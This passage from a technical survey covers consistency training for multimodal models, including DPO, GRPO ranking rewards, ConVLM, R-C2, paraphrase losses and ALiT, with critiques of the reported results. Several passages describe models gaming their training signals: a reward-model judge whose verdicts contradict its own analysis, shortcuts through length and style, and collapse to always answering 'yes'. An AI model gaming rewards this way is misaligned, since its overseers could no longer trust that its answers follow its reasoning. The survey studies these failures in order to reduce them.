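Video-R2's GRPO stage took 54.4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 3.8 hours for supervised fine-tuning on twice as many examples. Much of the difference comes from generating eight rollouts per question. Each rollout also needs one call to extract timestamps and another to check consistency, which adds up to about 77,000 calls for one pass through 4,804 questions.

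Faithful GRPO needs far more judging. Its 1,000 training steps, with 128 questions per step and five rollouts per question, produce about 640,000 rollouts. Each correct rollout needs one verdict on consistency and one for every sentence that makes a claim about the image. Training for consistency alone gave the lowest inconsistency rate and half of the accuracy gain without checking individual sentences, which suggests a way to reduce the judging.

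CORA's classifier takes the least compute of the judges to run during training, but its labels took a lot of compute to produce. GPT-5 judged about 719,000 responses for the original analysis, and the classifier's dataset used about an eighth of them. The labels cover only spatial questions, maths and one family of puzzles, and even within maths the classifier missed about a quarter of the responses that GPT-5 had marked as inconsistent. Using it for charts or video would probably require new labels.

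## Preference optimisation and ranking rewards

A judge can also compare responses instead of scoring each one separately. Preference optimisation trains a model directly on these comparisons, and GRPO can use them through a ranking reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

The most common form of preference optimisation is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has a question with its image, $x$, a preferred response, $y_w$, and a rejected one, $y_l$. Training minimises

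$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before DPO, so $\Delta$ measures how much more probable training has made a response. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the fixed copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the preferred response ten times as probable as before and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49 with $\beta = 0.1$.

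A preference pair can represent consistency between a reasoning trace and its answer. For example, in the maths problem whose correct answer is 10, both responses submit 10, but the preferred trace derives 10 and the rejected trace derives −11. Because the submitted answers are the same, the model can't lower the loss by learning which answer is right, as it could if one were right and the other wrong.

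Such a pair still doesn't force the model to follow its trace. The probability of a response is the probability of the trace times the probability of the answer given that trace. Write $c_w$ and $c_l$ for the two traces and $a$ for the shared answer. The bracket in the loss is then

$$\big[\Delta(c_w) - \Delta(c_l)\big] + \big[\Delta(a \mid c_w) - \Delta(a \mid c_l)\big].$$

The first difference is about which trace the model writes, and the second is about how strongly each trace leads to the answer. Training can lower the loss by changing only the first, so that the model derives −11 less often. The model would then contradict itself less on this problem without learning to base its answers on its traces.

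*Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) uses pairs close to this design. Its models read a photograph and a tweet, then give a damage rating and a rationale. Both responses in a pair give the correct rating, and human annotation determines which is preferred. But the preferred response is the one with better reasoning in general, so a rejected rationale needn't contradict its rating.

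*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) builds preference pairs for text-only models from five explanations of the same decision. It measures which parts of the input influenced the decision and which influenced each explanation, which goes further than checking that the explanation and decision agree. The explanation that most closely matches the decision on this measure is preferred, and the one that matches least is rejected.

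### Whether DPO changes the trace or only the answer

There is little direct evidence on whether DPO makes a multimodal model's traces match its answers. Most studies measure accuracy or hallucination, which in this field means describing things that aren't in the image.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, found signs that ordinary DPO mainly trains the answer. During training with an existing method, OPA-DPO, the gap between preferred and rejected responses grew faster in the answers than in the traces. They then trained a model on pairs with identical traces and different answers. It hallucinated about as often as the model trained on complete pairs, so the latter had apparently learned little from the differences between traces.

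Their own method, RC-DPO, adds a second loss that keeps only the second difference in the formula above:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(a_w \mid c_w) - \Delta(a_w \mid c_l)]\big).$$

The method trains the model to make the correct answer $a_w$ more probable after a good trace $c_w$ than after a damaged trace $c_l$. It damages a trace by deleting the 20% of its words that depend most on the image. The table gives the percentage of image descriptions that mention an object not in the image, for four open 7-billion-parameter reasoning models.

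| Model | Original | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

These results don't show whether traces and answers agree more often, because a response can be hallucinated but consistent, as when the trace invents a dog and the answer names it. RC-DPO also never trains on an outright contradiction, since a damaged trace lacks evidence for the answer rather than supporting a different one. It might even make some errors worse. Lyu and colleagues found that models often answer correctly despite a false sentence in the trace, but a model can lower RC-DPO's loss by giving the correct answer less often after a bad trace.

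A model can also hallucinate less by describing less. On another benchmark, RC-DPO cut the share of R1-Onevision's responses that contained hallucinations from 35.6% to 20.8%, but the model also mentioned fewer of the objects present (59.5%, down from 63.7%).

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) tested how much of DPO's effect on yes/no questions comes from answering "yes" less often. It used POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in an image. The researchers shifted the original model's preference between "yes" and "no" by one constant, so that it answered "yes" as often as the DPO-trained model. Across four trained models, the two versions differed in accuracy by at most 0.79 points and gave the same answer to between 94.1% and 99.4% of questions, so DPO had mostly changed how readily the models said "yes".

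### Paired questions before and after DPO

In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) report the clearest before-and-after result on linked questions. They took correct answers from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o change one detail in each, such as "four planes" to "six planes". This gave 30,000 pairs in which the rejected response has nearly the same wording and length as the preferred one.

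They tested the models on NaturalBench, where each group has two questions and two images. The scores below are presumably the percentage of groups answered entirely correctly, since guessing on single two-option questions would give 50%.

| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.7 | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.9 | 13.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 24.3 | 15.1 | 25.7 |
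| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.8 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 | 23.8 | 32.8 |

DPO raised the score of all six models by a statistically significant amount. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered every score, so DPO's comparison with a wrong answer seems to matter. But the gains were small for the Qwen models, and a group score also rises when a model is simply right more often.

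Part of the gain may also come from the models answering "yes" less often. The original models answered "yes" too often on NaturalBench, and after DPO they leaned towards "no". The shift was largest in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which also gained the most. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception and reasoning. Matching the DPO-trained models' rate of "yes" answers to that of the original models, as in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, would show how much of the gain remains.

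The choice of pairs matters too. Five other preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 12.6% and 13.5% on NaturalBench, close to the original's 12.7%. In four of the datasets behind them, the two responses differ in length by 15 to 27 tokens on average, compared with 3 in VaPR. Models trained with DPO can exploit such differences. The model trained on one of these datasets, POVID, very quickly learned to tell preferred from rejected responses, and Wadhawan and colleagues take this as a sign that it was learning from style and length. Pairs meant to teach consistency would have the same problem if contradictory traces tended to be longer or messier than sound ones.

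In *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models change their answers when the events in a video are rearranged. When Qwen2-VL-7B had correctly given the order of events in the original video, it repeated that order for 83.7% of the rearranged versions. The study calls this a flip rate, although it counts answers that stayed the same. PanoDPO, a variant of DPO, adds preference pairs built from misleading videos and questions, and Liang and colleagues report that it makes models more robust.

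Two other video studies are less informative about inconsistency. *Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs* (Vani, Jena and colleagues, 2025) paired answers based on the correct order of scenes with answers based on a shuffled order. Accuracy rose on seven benchmarks, but this doesn't show that answers to linked questions became more compatible. *POVQA* (2025) trained a model on answers with rationales, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO. After DPO, some measures of the rationales improved, while the answers stayed about as good or got slightly worse. Because *POVQA* scores rationales and answers separately, these results can't show whether they agree with each other.

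Some evidence from text-only models suggests that DPO can make traces and answers more consistent. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examined the traces whose faithfulness scores rose most after DPO. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes the same analysis and specifies that the model was Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 100 questions from OpenBookQA. Fifteen traces had some of the largest gains on at least two measures, often because the reasoning now supported the answer better. Four of the fifteen led to wrong answers, although the model had originally answered about 89% of questions correctly. The researchers selected these traces for their large gains, so they can't be used to estimate an inconsistency rate.

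### Ranking the correct rollouts

DPO normally uses pairs collected before training. Groupwise Ranking Reward, which Jia and colleagues propose in *Prioritizing the Best*, instead compares the rollouts that GRPO samples as it trains:

1. The model writes eight rollouts, and a program picks out those with the correct answer.
2. A text-only judge, gpt-oss-20b, reads all the correct rollouts together with the question and the reference answer. It looks for contradictions, gaps and calculation mistakes, then ranks the rollouts. Its instructions call for a tie unless there is a clear difference in quality.
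3. Each correct rollout gets one point for every correct rollout ranked below it and half a point for every tie. The method divides the points by the number of other correct rollouts.
4. The method subtracts the average score and adds the result to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer.

If $K$ rollouts are correct, and rollout $i$ ranks above $b_i$ of them and ties with $e_i$, its score and total reward are

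$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}e_i}{K-1}, \qquad R_i = 1 + s_i - \bar{s}.$$

Suppose four rollouts are correct, and the judge puts one first, ties two in the middle and puts one last.

| Rank | Points | Score | Centred score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tied | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Tied | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Last | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The average score is always 0.5, because each comparison awards exactly one point. A correct rollout therefore gets at least 0.5 in total, and a wrong one gets 0. If the other four rollouts in this group of eight are wrong, the advantages are +1.79 for the first, +0.89 for each of the tied pair, 0 for the last and −0.89 for each wrong rollout. Training neither reinforces nor discourages the rollout with zero advantage. Once more than half of a group is correct, a correct rollout that ranks last without a tie gets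 a negative advantage.

In the earlier group of four, only A and B are correct, but B's trace supports a different answer from the one it gives. If the judge ranks A above B, A gets +1.63 and B gets 0. This is stricter than GRPO-CARE's bonus, which leaves B with +0.58.

The ranking can't help when a group has only one correct rollout, which keeps its full reward even if its answer contradicts its trace. The ranking is also purely relative, so if every correct rollout contradicts its trace, the least bad one can still earn a bonus.

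### Ranking compared with separate scores

Jia and colleagues compared the ranking with two ways of scoring each rollout separately. One averages the step scores from a process reward model, which is trained to mark individual reasoning steps as right or wrong. The other has gpt-oss-20b score each rollout's reasoning from 0 to 1. All versions start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives averages, in percent, over 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. Reliability-conditioned accuracy leaves out correct answers that the trace doesn't support.

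| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| With step-by-step scores | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| With separate judging | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| With ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Ranking rewards scored highest on reliability-conditioned accuracy, 7.3 points above outcome-only training. About two thirds of that gain came from fewer correct-but-inconsistent responses. Ranking also beat separate judging by 2.4 points, but nearly all of that lead came from higher accuracy, because separate judging had already removed most of the inconsistency among correct answers.

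The ranking also affected wrong answers, which the judge never ranks. Wrong answers that conflicted with their traces made up about 13% of all responses after outcome-only training and about 2% with ranking. The overall inconsistency rate was about 19% after outcome-only training and about 3% with ranking. On open-ended questions, both models answered 44.7% correctly, but the inconsistency rate was 14.71% without ranking and 2.75% with it.

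Step-by-step scoring kept the correct-but-inconsistent rate low but lost nearly all of the accuracy gain. Jia and colleagues suggest that the process reward model became less reliable as the trained model's responses became less like those it had learned to score. The way the rewards combine may also have contributed, since a wrong answer whose steps all pass gets 1 point, the same as a correct answer whose steps all fail. The process reward model also scores the trace without the submitted answer, so its score doesn't directly measure whether the two match.

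The comparison with separate judging doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either. The ranking judge gets the reference answer and only correct rollouts, while the separate judge gets no reference answer and can give points to wrong rollouts. Giving the separate judge the reference answer and only correct rollouts would make the test fairer. The formula for converting ranks to rewards seems to matter less, since the four tested gave reliability-conditioned accuracies between 53.2% and 54.7%.

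Jia and colleagues argue that ranking works better partly because its rewards are more stable. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 questions and repeated the judging four times. The variance of a response's reward averaged 0.026 with separate judging and 0.016 with ranking.

This test probably favours ranking. Wrong responses always get a ranking reward of zero, so their variance is zero. If half of the responses were wrong and the average included them, the variance among the correct ones would be about 0.032, higher than the average for separate judging. Ties also lower the variance, and a judge that called every group a tie would have zero variance without distinguishing better responses from worse ones. One practical advantage of ranking is that it needs at most one call to the judge per question instead of eight.

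### A judge whose verdict contradicts its analysis

The judges that make these comparisons can have the same fault as the models they train. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare two responses to a question about an image. The model writes an analysis between think tags, then outputs 1 or 2 to indicate the better response. During reinforcement learning, it received a reward when its choice matched the known preference.

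During training, the model's analysis sometimes concluded that response 2 was better, but its verdict was response 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rewarding only the verdict. With two options, even a random verdict is right half the time, so the model can often earn the reward without following its analysis.

They added a second copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to check whether the analysis and the verdict agree. The total reward is

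$$R = r_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{cons}}) + 0.5\,r_{\text{format}}.$$

A response in the required format earns 2 points if its verdict is correct and its analysis supports that verdict, 1.5 if the verdict is correct but the analysis doesn't support it, and 0.5 if the verdict is wrong. As in Faithful GRPO, consistency counts only when the verdict is correct.

The finished judge chose the preferred response in 71.9% of cases on VL Reward-Bench, compared with 64.8% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Zhang and colleagues say that removing the consistency reward led to severe hallucination and made stable evaluation difficult. But they give no score for that version and no inconsistency rate for any version, so it isn't clear how often the judge contradicted itself or how much the reward helped.

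The judge's verdicts also vary between attempts. Taking the majority of 15 verdicts raised accuracy on VL Reward-Bench to 76.5%. At least one of the 15 was correct for nearly every pair, including nearly all those where the majority was wrong. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could potentially classify every pair correctly, but random guessing between two options would also be right at least once in 15 attempts for more than 99.99% of pairs.

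## Training for agreement across questions and modalities

Rewards that compare a reasoning trace with its own answer involve only one question at a time, so they don't directly discourage contradictions between answers to different questions. To reduce those contradictions, researchers train the model on two versions of a question, or on the same question posed once with a picture and once with text, and reward consistent answers.

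### ConVLM's reward for linked questions

Jing and colleagues trained ConVLM from Qwen2.5-VL on pairs of linked questions about 5,000 photographs. GPT-4.1 wrote the pairs much as it did for ConVBench. Each pair had a yes/no question, a two-option question and an answer key for both. Nobody checked these pairs, and Jing and colleagues found that the answer keys were often wrong.

During GRPO training, the model writes $G = 8$ responses to each question. Let $o_i^1$ and $o_i^2$ be the $i$-th responses to the two questions, and let $c$ be 1 if two responses agree and 0 if they don't. Jing and colleagues tried two agreement rewards for $o_i^1$:

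$$r_{\text{sample}} = c(o_i^1, o_i^2), \qquad r_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} c(o_i^1, o_j^2).$$

The sample-wise reward compares each response with the same-numbered response to the other question, while the group-wise reward compares it with all eight. Suppose the third response to "Has the batter hit the ball?" is right, and six of the eight responses about the ball's direction are right but the third is wrong. The third response about the batter gets 0 under the sample-wise reward and 0.75 under the group-wise one. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026), which uses GRPO for spatial reasoning, also has to turn scores for pairs of answers into a reward for each response.

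ConVLM uses the sample-wise version and adds half of it to the accuracy reward, which gives four reward levels.

| Answer | Agrees with the linked answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| correct | yes | 1.5 |
| correct | no | 1 |
| wrong | yes | 0.5 |
| wrong | no | 0 |

Jing and colleagues intended the agreement reward to make training less sensitive to errors in the answer key. But their agreement check uses the same key, counting two answers as agreeing if both match it or neither does. If the key is wrong for both questions, a model that answers both correctly gets 0.5 per answer instead of nothing, but it would get 1.5 per answer for repeating the key's mistakes. If the key is wrong for only one question, two correct answers count as disagreeing.

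The agreement reward also adds less information than it seems to. The model answers the two questions separately, so how well a response agrees with its partner depends only on whether it matches the key and how often the partner does. If a share $p$ of the responses to the linked question match the key, a correct response earns an average agreement reward of $p$ and a wrong one earns $1-p$. The average gap in total reward between a correct and a wrong response is therefore

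$$1 + 0.5\,(2p - 1) = 0.5 + p.$$

With the group-wise reward, all correct responses to a question get the same total reward, and all wrong ones get the same lower total. GRPO's normalisation turns these totals into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so adding group-wise agreement to the accuracy reward should have no effect on training.

Sample-wise agreement does change the advantages, but partly at random. If all eight responses about the batter are right but only four of the eight about the ball's direction are, four of the batter responses get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. Which ones get +1 depends only on how the responses are numbered.

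### What ConVLM gained

On ConVBench, the 7-billion-parameter ConVLM scored 20 points higher than the original model in consistency and 34 points higher in robust accuracy. Much of the gain in consistency comes from higher accuracy. If errors on the two questions were independent, the rise in single-question accuracy from about 56% to 80% would alone account for about 17 of the 20 points.

The table compares ways of training the 3-billion-parameter model. All scores are percentages. V\*Bench is a separate set of 191 questions about natural images.

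| Training | Consistency | Robust accuracy | V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Agreement only, sample-wise | 67.1 | 61.7 | 75.5 |
| Agreement only, group-wise | 66.8 | 59.2 | 72.8 |
| Accuracy plus 0.3 times agreement | 67.4 | 60.3 | 76.3 |
| Accuracy plus 0.5 times agreement (ConVLM) | 69.3 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| GRPO on 5,000 examples from another dataset | 49.9 | 41.7 | 75.4 |
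| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.6 | 67.0 | 57.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 73.8 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

None of these runs trains on the linked questions with the accuracy reward alone. Jing and colleagues label one run as having no consistency reward, but that run still uses the reward, with its weight lowered from 0.5 to 0.3. The comparison therefore can't show how much the consistency reward adds to ordinary GRPO.

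The differences in scores between the two agreement weights, 1.9 points for consistency and 4.2 for robust accuracy, may be largely noise. With 686 pairs, each robust accuracy score has a standard error of almost two points. Lowering the agreement weight also reduced robust accuracy more than removing the accuracy reward altogether, which would be strange if both differences were real.

The training questions seem to matter more than the agreement reward. Supervised fine-tuning, which has no such reward, gave slightly higher scores than ConVLM on both ConVBench measures. The training pairs closely resemble the benchmark's, and most of the photos come from the same collection, so some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with this kind of question.

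ConVLM transferred to other benchmarks much better than the fine-tuned model, whose V\*Bench score fell below the original model's. But GRPO on the other dataset produced about 11 of the 16 points ConVLM gained on V\*Bench. On InfoVQA, which mainly requires reading text in infographics, the score rose from 64.3 to 69.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 80.7 to 81.9 for the larger one.

### R-C2: from an answer back to a question

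R-C2, a method that Zhang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, trains a model to answer alike from a picture and from text with the same content. It works like this:

1. The method takes a candidate answer, such as "Michael Phelps" for an infographic about Olympic medals.
2. The model reads the infographic, as a picture or as text, and writes a question to which "Michael Phelps" is the answer.
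3. The model answers the new question from the picture and from the text.
4. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the candidate and 0 if it doesn't.

The question can come from the picture or the text, and so can the answer, which gives four routes. For web pages, the text is the page's HTML. When a dataset has only images, the model writes a description of each image to serve as the text.

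Zhang and colleagues compare this with majority voting, which rewards the most common answer even when it is wrong. Voting can also fail when pictures and text lead to different answers. In one of their examples, the vote was tied because three responses to one form of a web page named its correct category and three responses to the other form named a wrong one.

R-C2's advantage is that it writes a question to suit the answer, so a candidate answer that is wrong for the original question may be right for the new one. For example, if a model reads the wrong bar of a chart and answers 50, it can still write a valid question about the bar whose value is 50.

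This can still reinforce mistakes. A model that misreads a bar of 40 as 50 can write a question about that bar and get a reward for answering 50 again. Independent text such as HTML might expose the error, but a description written by the same model could repeat it.

The model can also write questions that don't match the picture. For a science picture about the mass and speed of particles in two samples, it wrote a question about the concentration of "compound X" after incubation. Zhang and colleagues generate all the questions before training, so such mistakes stay in the training data.

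Averaged over seven datasets, R-C2 raised the share of questions with matching picture and text answers from 67.0% to 72.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 72.9% to 76.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Voting across both forms reached 72.1% and 76.0%, less than one point below R-C2 for each model. R-C2's lead in accuracy was slightly larger for the smaller model, at 1.5 points from text and 1.8 from pictures.

Even this comparison probably favours R-C2. On the two datasets where Zhang and colleagues compare sources of candidate answers, the main results match those of the version that starts from the dataset's correct answers, although they describe the reward as label-free. Voting did not use the correct answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B in percent, with accuracy averaged over pictures and text. VWA contains questions about shopping web pages, and A-OKVQA contains questions about photographs.

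| Training | A-OKVQA accuracy | A-OKVQA consistency | VWA accuracy | VWA consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 67.8 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| Voting across both forms | 81.0 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| R-C2, model's own answers | 79.5 | 77.6 | 70.1 | 68.2 |
| R-C2, dataset's answers | 82.0 | 80.3 | 70.8 | 67.1 |

On both datasets, R-C2 produced less consistency than voting when it used the model's own answers. Its accuracy was higher than voting's on VWA and lower on A-OKVQA. These results give little support to the claim that working back from answers is better than voting when no correct answers are available.

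Much of the gain also came without switching between picture and text. On ScienceQA, consistency rose from 74.9% to 81.2% when the model wrote and answered each question from the same form, and to 84.9% with all four routes. Training on examples where the two forms had led to different answers also helped. With the total fixed at 3,200 examples, increasing the share of these from zero to half raised consistency from 79.5% to 82.6%.

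### Paraphrase training and collapse to one answer

For chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B to give a question and its paraphrase the same probabilities of "yes" and "no". They used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If $P$ and $P'$ are the model's probabilities for the two wordings, the consistency loss is the symmetric KL divergence:

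$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') + D_{\text{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P)\big].$$

With only two possible answers, this simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - p')(m - m'),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of "yes" and $m$ and $m'$ are the margins (the log-odds of "yes"). In the earlier pleural effusion example, the margins were 8.75 and −0.625, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.9998 and 0.35. The loss is about 3.05. It falls to zero if both wordings get the same margin, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

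Within the first pass through the data, training with this loss alone made the model answer "yes" to every question. Paraphrases then had almost identical margins, but accuracy fell to chance, which is 50% on the test set of 79 "yes" and 79 "no" questions. Always answering "yes" gives a flip rate of zero despite this low accuracy.

Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore added a loss for wrong answers. If $y$ is the correct answer, the total is

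$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} - \log P(y) - \log P'(y).$$

If the model gives both wordings a margin of 8.75 in favour of "yes" when the correct answer is "no", the consistency loss is zero, but the accuracy terms add about 17.5. A constant answer therefore produces a large total loss.

With the combined loss and 500 training pairs, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from 23 questions to 7. The average difference in margin fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy also fell, from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three fewer correct answers. On PadChest, which the model hadn't trained on, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

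The study reports no run with the accuracy loss alone, so some of the reduction may come from ordinary training on correct answers. The consistency loss probably contributed too, since consistency improved less in preliminary tests when accuracy had more weight.

Training a model to ignore wording can also be risky. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature in MedGemma that was strongly active for questions about whether pneumothorax was present and inactive for questions about ruling it out. Changes in this feature contributed to at least one unwanted flip, but the model needs to distinguish the two kinds of question to answer both correctly. Training that weakens the distinction could lower the flip rate on paraphrases but make the model worse at questions about ruling something out.

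### Why agreement alone worked for ConVLM

ConVLM improved with an agreement reward alone, while MedGemma collapsed with a consistency loss alone. One difference is that ConVLM's agreement check uses an answer key, but this doesn't fully explain the results. When two equivalent questions have two options each, the key is used only to determine which answers match, so two wrong answers also earn the full agreement reward.

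A more likely explanation is that which answers match varies between ConVLM's question pairs. With paraphrases, "yes" always matches "yes", so a model can satisfy the consistency loss without looking at the image. In ConVLM's pairs, "yes" may match option A for one image and option B for the next. If the options were balanced, a model that always answered "yes" and "A" would give matching answers only about half the time.

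ConVLM also started from a model that was right more often than wrong, which matters when agreement is the only reward. The average advantage of a correct response over a wrong one is then proportional to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is again the share of correct responses to the linked question. The reward therefore favours correct answers when $p$ is above one half and wrong answers when it is below. The original 3-billion-parameter model answered about 62% of ConVBench's single questions correctly, so training probably favoured correct answers on average, whereas it might have made a weaker model consistently wrong.

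A model could still earn ConVLM's full agreement reward by writing nonsense for both questions, because answers that match no option are marked wrong and two wrong answers count as agreeing. The trained model apparently didn't learn to do this, since its accuracy rose.

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only study, argues that a KL penalty keeps a model from drifting towards generic responses during consistency training. The penalty can't have protected ConVLM, because Jing and colleagues set its weight to zero.

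The training method may also have helped prevent collapse. MedGemma's loss directly pulls the probabilities for two wordings together, while GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses GRPO to reward similar responses to paraphrases of a text question. For questions with long, open-ended answers, it reports that consistency improved without an accuracy reward, even though a model could maximise the similarity reward by writing the same text every time. But GRPO doesn't rule out collapse, as Shafayat and colleagues found when they rewarded majority answers for long enough.

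Adding negated questions to MedGemma's consistency training would test the explanation about matching answers. The model would have to give the same answer to "Is there an effusion?" and its paraphrase, but the opposite answer to "Is the X-ray free of effusion?". Always saying "yes" would fail the second requirement, even without a loss for wrong answers.

### Training an answer to change

Negated questions such as "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" need the opposite of paraphrase training, because the answer to the original question is now wrong. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues proposed Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which amplifies the change that negation already causes in the model's scores for possible answers.

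Let $z$ be the original model's scores for the first word of the answer and $z_{\text{neg}}$ its scores when the question is negated. The target scores are

$$\tilde z = z + \beta\,(z_{\text{neg}} - z), \qquad \beta \geq 1.$$

ALiT uses the smallest $\beta$ that puts another word ahead of the original answer by a required margin. This margin is proportional to the gap between the model's top two answers to the original question, so a confident answer needs a larger correction.

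Suppose "blue" scores 10 and "red" scores 6 for the original question, and negation changes these to 8 and 7. The model still answers "blue". If the required margin is half of the original gap of 4, "red" must lead by 2. Setting $\beta = 2$ gives "blue" a target of 6 and "red" a target of 8. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{neg}})\,\|\,\tilde p\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}},$$

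where $\tilde p$ contains the probabilities from the target scores and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$ penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on text-only factual questions and tested it on five other datasets, two of them visual. The table gives average percentages over these five. The third column shows how often a changed answer was still of the right kind, such as another colour. Diversity is 100% minus the most common answer's share of all answers, averaged over kinds of answer.

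| Training | Answer changed | Right kind of answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

DPO almost eliminated repeated answers, but nearly half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. Supervised fine-tuning made the model rely on a few alternatives, another form of partial collapse. When the original answer was itself the model's most common alternative, supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. ALiT's accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same.

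The improvement carried over from the training questions to other datasets. But the average combines text and images, so it doesn't show how much visual answers improved. Yoon and colleagues also don't test whether ALiT affects answers to ordinary paraphrases.

### Adapting the model to each query

Test-time consistency, the method Chou and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the model's weights while it answers a query. It uses several versions of the query, such as rewordings or restyled images:

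1. The model answers every version.
2. The method groups answers with similar wording and takes the most common answer from the largest group as a provisional label.
3. It updates the weights to make the model give this label for every version. A second loss brings the versions' average word probabilities closer together.
4. The method repeats the update, usually one to four times in all. An adaptive version keeps the step at which the answers are most alike.

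This doesn't require correct answers, but like majority voting, it can reinforce a common mistake. The table gives results, in percent, for Qwen2-VL-7B on MM-R3 with the adaptive version. Consistency is the share of answer pairs that are similar in meaning.

| Task | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | 65.8 | 93.6 | 66.7 | 72.1 |
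| Restyled image | 61.7 | 99.1 | 21.1 | 22.6 |
| Masked object | 34.6 | 99.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 |

On restyled images, the model became almost perfectly consistent, but its accuracy was still below 23%. Exact accuracy is a strict measure for two-sentence descriptions, but the masked-object task, which has short answers, shows much the same pattern.

The provisional label accounts for most of the effect. On reworded questions, LLaVA-NeXT's consistency rose from 52.3% to 85.6% with the label alone, to 52.9% with the probability loss alone, and to 90.2% with both. Returning the most common answer for every version of a question would give perfect consistency without changing the weights, so the method's accuracy gain is more meaningful than its consistency score.

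Chou and colleagues also compared test-time consistency with ordinary fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5. On reworded questions, their test-time method was more consistent (79.1% versus 63.8%) but slightly less accurate. On masked objects, the two methods were similarly consistent, but fine-tuning raised accuracy to 63.9%, compared with 31.0% for the test-time method. Repeated answers to one query contain little information about how to recognise a hidden object.

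The method avoids a separate training run, but it makes every query slower and requires access to the model's weights. It also needs several equivalent versions of the query. When Chou and colleagues tested it on ordinary questions from another dataset, they had GPT-4V write three rewordings of each.

### Whether reducing one kind of inconsistency reduces the other

None of these studies reports trace-answer inconsistency alongside agreement between linked questions. In ConVLM, Jing and colleagues prompt the model to reason step by step, so they could have measured both, but they scored only the final answers. Zhang and colleagues ask for only a final answer in R-C2's prompts for charts, documents and infographics, and the medical study uses the probabilities that the first word is "yes" or "no". The studies that reward agreement between trace and answer, such as those on CORA and Faithful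 GRPO, don't test linked questions.
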